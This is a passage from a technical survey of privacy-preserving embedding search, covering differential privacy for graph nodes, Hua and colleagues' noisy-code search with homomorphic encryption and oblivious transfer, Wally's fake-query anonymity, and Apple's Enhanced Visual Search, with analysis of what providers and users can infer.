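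Protecting whole nodes this way is much harder. Xiang and colleagues found that GAP's analysis omits the case where the released vector belongs to the changed node. In that case, all the node's neighbours can change too. With up to $D$ neighbours, the noise has to be $2(D+1)$ times larger, or 22 times for $D=10$. After this correction, GAP classified only about 34% of Facebook nodes correctly at $\varepsilon=8$.

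A classifier can also tolerate noise that a single score can't, because it learns from thousands of nodes. Suppose two people compare embeddings of 512 coordinates at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. If each adds Gaussian noise to their own embedding, the error in the dot product has a standard deviation of about 1,260. If they instead compute the cosine under MPC and add one Laplace value, the standard deviation is 2.8, about 450 times smaller. But that is still larger than the score's entire range, from −1 to 1, and the bound on match rates applies to the output however the parties compute it.

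Joint matching models have no convenient earlier place to add the noise, because every layer produces thousands of values that depend on both graphs. The servers would have to run the whole network on secret shares and then add noise scaled to the full range of the score.

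## Document search with a noisy code and encrypted scores

Noise does less damage in a search than in a single comparison, because a rough first step only has to put the right document in a shortlist, and an exact comparison can then pick it out. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*. It uses a noisy binary code of the query to select the shortlist, homomorphic encryption (HE) to score the exact query against it, and oblivious transfer to deliver the chosen documents.

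The results are nearly as good as those of an ordinary search, and the protection adds less than half a second. But at the noise level needed for this accuracy and speed, the company running the search still learns the topic of each query and can often tell similar queries apart. Wally, a system from Apple researchers, hides each query among those of many other users. Its privacy guarantee is much stronger, but it needs thousands of people searching at the same time.

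### One query, step by step

Hua and colleagues consider a provider that sells access to a private collection. The user wants to hide the query, and the provider wants to release only the documents the user pays for. In advance, the provider computes a 256-bit code and an ordinary embedding for every document, and encrypts each document with its own key. A search then has five steps:

1. The user's device runs a special encoder on the query, adds noise and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. It sends the resulting 256 bits to the provider.
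2. The provider finds the $K$ documents whose codes differ from these in the fewest bits. It starts sending these documents, still encrypted, as a numbered list.
3. The device runs the ordinary encoder, encrypts the exact embedding with BFV and sends it. The provider multiplies it by the $K$ unencrypted document embeddings and returns the encrypted scores.
4. The device decrypts the scores and picks the best $k$ documents, typically 3 to 10.
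5. Through oblivious transfer, the device gets the keys to those $k$ documents and no others, and the provider doesn't learn which ones.

Oblivious transfer works by masking. Suppose three documents have the keys 50, 90 and 130. The provider adds the random masks 17, 201 and 66, modulo 256, and sends the results, 67, 35 and 196. A user who knows only the second mask can subtract it to recover the second key, since $35-201 \equiv 90 \pmod{256}$, but can't recover the other keys.

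The user has to obtain one mask without revealing which one. If there are two masks, the user can create two public keys whose product must equal a number fixed by the provider. The user chooses one public key along with its secret key. This determines the other public key, whose secret key the user can't work out. The provider encrypts one mask under each public key and can't tell which one the user can decrypt. Hua and colleagues use a faster protocol that needs such public-key steps only when a connection opens and stays secure even if the user cheats.

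| | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy code | sees it | sees it |
| Shortlist | sees it | sees only numbered positions |
| Exact query embedding | sees only a ciphertext | sees it |
| Scores | sees only a ciphertext | sees all $K$ |
| Choice of documents | sees only how many | sees it |
| Text of documents | sees all of it | sees at most $k$ documents |

One test query was about who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The documents closest to the noisy code were about Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th in the shortlist, and exact scoring moved it up to 5th.

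### Noise on a direction

Before rounding, the device scales the code to a vector $u$ of length 1. It then draws a random direction $y$ from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,u\cdot y}$, and releases the signs of $y$'s coordinates. Directions closer to $u$ are more likely, and a larger $\kappa$ means less noise.

A mechanism satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-directional privacy at radius $\rho$ if the ordinary DP inequality holds for any two directions $u$ and $u'$ separated by an angle of at most $\rho$, much as in Ball-DP. The densities for $u$ and $u'$ differ by a factor of at most $e^{\kappa\|u-u'\|}$, so setting $\kappa=\varepsilon/(2\sin(\rho/2))$ satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$. Outside the radius, the guarantee weakens in proportion to distance, as in metric DP.

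Hua and colleagues use a radius of 0.125 radians, or about 7 degrees. If all 256 coordinates are clearly positive or clearly negative, each is $\pm1/16$, and flipping the sign of one moves the vector by $2/16=0.125$, so the radius covers a difference of one bit. Two queries whose codes differ in $m$ bits get a guarantee of $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, which is $2\varepsilon$ for 4 bits and $10\varepsilon$ for 100. The aim is to make queries that differ only in a detail hard to tell apart, while queries on different topics remain distinguishable because they need different documents.

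A small shortlist can't hide the topic well, for the same reason that a single match can't be both accurate and strongly private. Suppose a shortlist of 2,000 from 2.68 million passages contains the right one 90% of the time. If the right passages are spread evenly over the collection, an unrelated query's shortlist would include that passage about 0.07% of the time. The ratio is about 1,200, so epsilon would have to be at least 7.1 for hiding a query among all others, whatever the noise.

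### Search quality

Without noise, a shortlist of 500 documents kept at least 98.8% of the quality of a full search on five collections of up to 5.4 million documents. With noise, the shortlist has to be longer. The table shows results for one encoder on Natural Questions, a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The measure is NDCG@10, which rates the top ten results from 0 to 1. A full search scores 0.585.

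| Noise | Epsilon | Delta | K = 200 | K = 500 | K = 1,000 | K = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| Directional | 64 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.569 | 0.573 | 0.580 |
| Directional | 32 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.533 | 0.547 | 0.562 |
| Directional | 16 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.297 | 0.344 | 0.422 |
| Directional | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Gaussian | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.552 | 0.566 | 0.571 | 0.578 |
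| Randomised response | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The protocol uses the version with a delta of 0, which needs an epsilon of 64 to come close to a full search. The version with a small delta looks better, with an epsilon of 16, but Hua and colleagues checked its privacy only at the edge of the radius, so they use it just for comparison.

Randomised response flips 46.1% of the bits at $\varepsilon=16$, which leaves little more than random noise. With a shortlist of 3,000, its average score across two encoders and three collections was 0.031, compared with about 0.54 for Gaussian noise and for directional noise with a small delta.

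This comparison is unfair to randomised response, which protects all 256 bits and so hides any query among all others. The Gaussian noise covers only a distance of 2, the effect of flipping one clear-cut bit before the vector is scaled to length 1. To cover a change in all 256 bits, a distance of 32, the noise would have to be 16 times as large, and it would then flip about 47% of the bits. The Gaussian noise therefore gives better search results because its privacy guarantee is weaker. Hua and colleagues have a reason to avoid randomised response, since a small change in direction can flip many bits that were close to zero, and a guarantee for single bits doesn't cover that.

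### Speed

The main result is for a pipeline in which the language model Qwen3-32B writes a 128-token answer from the retrieved passages. At $\varepsilon=64$ and $K=2{,}000$, the protection added 0.38 seconds to a total of 5.75 seconds, or 6.5%. Answers were about as good as with a full search. With a shortlist of 3,000, the model answered 50.0% of 500 questions exactly right, the same as without protection.

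The percentage is small mainly because the language model is slow. Ordinary search took 9 milliseconds, so the protected search took about 40 times as long. It also ran on 128 processor threads and a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, a search with a shortlist of 2,000 takes 0.83 seconds and transfers 9.4 MB, most of it encrypted documents that the user can't open.

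Hua and colleagues compared their system with four others at $\varepsilon=64$, over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. With a million passages, their system took 0.35 seconds. P²RAG, which splits the collection between two servers and scans all of it, took 5.0 seconds. RemoteRAG, which also uses a form of DP to make a shortlist, took 7.2 seconds. PANTHER (unrelated to the graph system of the same name) ran out of memory, and Pisces didn't finish within 27 minutes. With only 25,657 documents, the advantage over P²RAG was small: their system took 0.11 seconds and P²RAG took 0.16. P²RAG and PANTHER also hide the topic, which Hua's system doesn't, so part of its speed-up comes from a weaker guarantee.

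None of this protects a user from a provider that doesn't follow the protocol, for example by altering scores to promote certain documents. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) addresses this by having the provider commit to its data in advance and send a short proof with each encrypted result. The user checks the proof before decrypting. This method scores the whole collection, and Hua and colleagues say it takes minutes per query for a million passages.

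### What the provider can work out

At $\varepsilon=64$, the released direction is typically about 39 degrees from the true one. If all bits are clear-cut, this flips about 11% of them, or 27 of 256. A provider that has narrowed the query down to two candidates can then pick the right one about 89% of the time if their codes differ in one bit, and about 97% of the time if they differ in four. The noise therefore does little to hide even the details it is meant to protect. Hua and colleagues don't report how many bits separate real queries that differ in a detail.

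The stated epsilon makes the protection look weaker than it is. An 89% success rate means odds of about 8 to 1, while an epsilon of 64 allows odds of up to $e^{64}$, a 28-digit number. The bound is this high because, with a delta of 0, it must hold even for extremely unlikely outputs. With a delta of $10^{-6}$, the same noise has an epsilon of roughly 14, which explains why the search results at epsilon 64 resemble those of the small-delta version at epsilon 16.

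A provider could also compute the codes of a million plausible queries and look for the closest match to the noisy code. The true query's code would differ from it in about 27 bits, compared with about 128 for an unrelated query if the bits are balanced and independent. Only the true query and its close variants would remain as candidates.

Hua and colleagues instead tested attacks that reconstruct text or infer its properties. The first row of the table shows the share of passages for which an attacker found a text with a similar meaning. The other two rows show F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

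| | Ordinary embedding | Code without noise | Code at ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text found | 92% | 59% | 25% |
| Topic, four options | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Author, 50 options | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Rounding to bits and adding noise both make the text harder to reconstruct, but its topic remains almost as easy to guess. The attackers also did not try to remove the noise first, a step that greatly improved Wang and colleagues' attack on noisy embeddings.

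Hua and colleagues defend large budgets by pointing out that the 2020 US census used an epsilon of 19.61. But that budget covered a whole set of published tables, whereas an epsilon of 64 covers a one-bit difference in one query.

The budget also adds up across queries, and the provider knows which account sent each one. If a user repeats a query exactly, the device sends the stored code again, so the provider can't average out the noise. But a reworded query gets fresh noise. If three rewordings have nearly the same underlying code, the provider can take a majority vote on each bit, which cuts the share of wrong bits from 11% to about 3%.

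### What the user can work out

The user receives $K$ exact scores per query, with no DP noise, which exposes the provider's embeddings to the linear-algebra attack described earlier. The system doesn't check that the encrypted vector matches the code, so the user can send the same code each time to get the same shortlist, but encrypt a different probe. After 768 queries, the user has the complete embeddings of 2,000 documents but has paid for only a few documents per query. An inversion attack could then recover some of their text.

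Hua and colleagues acknowledge that exact scores leak information and propose limiting how often each account can score the same document. Fewer than 768 scores aren't enough to determine the embedding exactly. But text embeddings vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, as noted earlier, so a much smaller number of scores may give a good estimate. A user with several accounts can also collect more scores than the limit allows for one.

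The small error inside each returned ciphertext depends on the document embeddings, so it could leak information about them to the user, who holds the key needed to study it. To prevent this, the provider adds enough random error to hide the information without changing the scores. The proof of this protection assumes that users encrypt their queries correctly.

### Hiding in a crowd

*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the choice of documents exact and hides who is asking. The server divides its collection into, say, 256 clusters of similar items and gives every device the cluster centres. A device finds the centre nearest to its query, then sends that cluster's number unencrypted and the query's exact embedding encrypted with BFV. The server scores only that cluster and returns the encrypted scores. An anonymisation service between the device and the server removes the sender's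 address, and each query uses new encryption keys so that the server can't link queries by their keys.

The server can still count the queries to each cluster, which might reveal that a particular person was interested in a rare topic. Devices therefore also send fake queries at random times within an epoch, a period lasting seconds to minutes. The number of fakes follows a negative binomial distribution, which gives whole numbers that are never negative. Many small independent draws add up to one large draw of the same kind, so thousands of devices can produce the right total without coordinating.

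The formula proved by Asi and colleagues gives about 6,500 fake queries per cluster, with a standard deviation of about 800, so the server can't reliably detect one extra real query. The guarantee for each epoch is $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=2^{-26}$, and it covers any change to a person's query, including a change of topic. The fakes don't reduce accuracy, because devices ignore the answers to them. They hide each person's query as noise does in statistics over many records, because the server sees only counts to which half a million people contribute.

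With 3.2 million documents and 500,000 users, a query to one cluster transfers 0.56 MB and uses about 0.4 core-seconds, including its share of fakes. A search in Hua and colleagues' system can take up to 50 thread-seconds, but that system also protects the provider's documents. Asi and colleagues estimate that Tiptoe, an earlier system that processes the whole collection for every query, transfers 17.4 MB and uses about 11 core-seconds.

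Searching one cluster often misses the best document. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first, was 0.12 with one cluster and 0.18 with five. Pacmann, a system that searches a graph of documents, scored 0.26 but has to store 614 MB on each device.

The reported overhead for Wally may be too low. For 256 clusters and 500,000 users, the proven formula requires about 3.3 fake queries per user, but Asi and colleagues give "fewer than 2" in their text and 0.3 in a table. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but the proof doesn't cover those lower numbers. Using 3.3 could double or triple the overhead of each query.

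Wally also needs many users, because they share the work of producing fake queries. With 100,000 users, each has to send about 17 fakes. With fewer than about 6,500, each would have to send more than 256, and it would be more efficient to query every cluster, which hides the user's choice completely. Malicious users who send no fakes weaken everyone's protection, but if they make up 10% of users, the honest ones can compensate by sending 11% more fakes.

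Here too, privacy loss adds up from one epoch to the next. The anonymisation service must also not collude with the server, since together they could link queries to people.

Users learn the exact score of every document in a cluster, about 12,500 documents in this example. Wally is not designed to protect the collection, so this matters only if the collection is secret.

### Apple's photo search

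Apple uses this design in Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people search their photos for landmarks. A model on the device looks for a part of the photo that may show a landmark, computes an embedding of it, rounds the embedding to 8 bits per coordinate and encrypts it with BFV. The device also uses a stored list of cluster centres to pick the closest part of Apple's landmark database. It sends the query, along with fake queries, through a relay run by another company. The server returns encrypted scores and the names of candidate landmarks, and a second model on the device chooses among them using location and other data.

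According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the feature has been available since iOS 18, iPadOS 18 and macOS Sequoia, and users can turn it off. Apple says it doesn't store the requests after returning the results and can't link them to an account or device. Apple's December 2025 notice, *Photos & Privacy*, still lists HE, DP and the relay as protections.

The landmark database isn't secret and many people use the feature, so Wally's two main limitations matter less here. Apple states a guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.8$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$ for each user's whole photo library, which is much stronger than a guarantee for a single query. Apple doesn't explain how this budget covers a growing library. If each epoch used $\varepsilon=0.1$, as in Wally, simple addition would use up the budget after eight epochs, so Apple must use much less per epoch, send many photos in the same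 epoch or limit how often a device can search.
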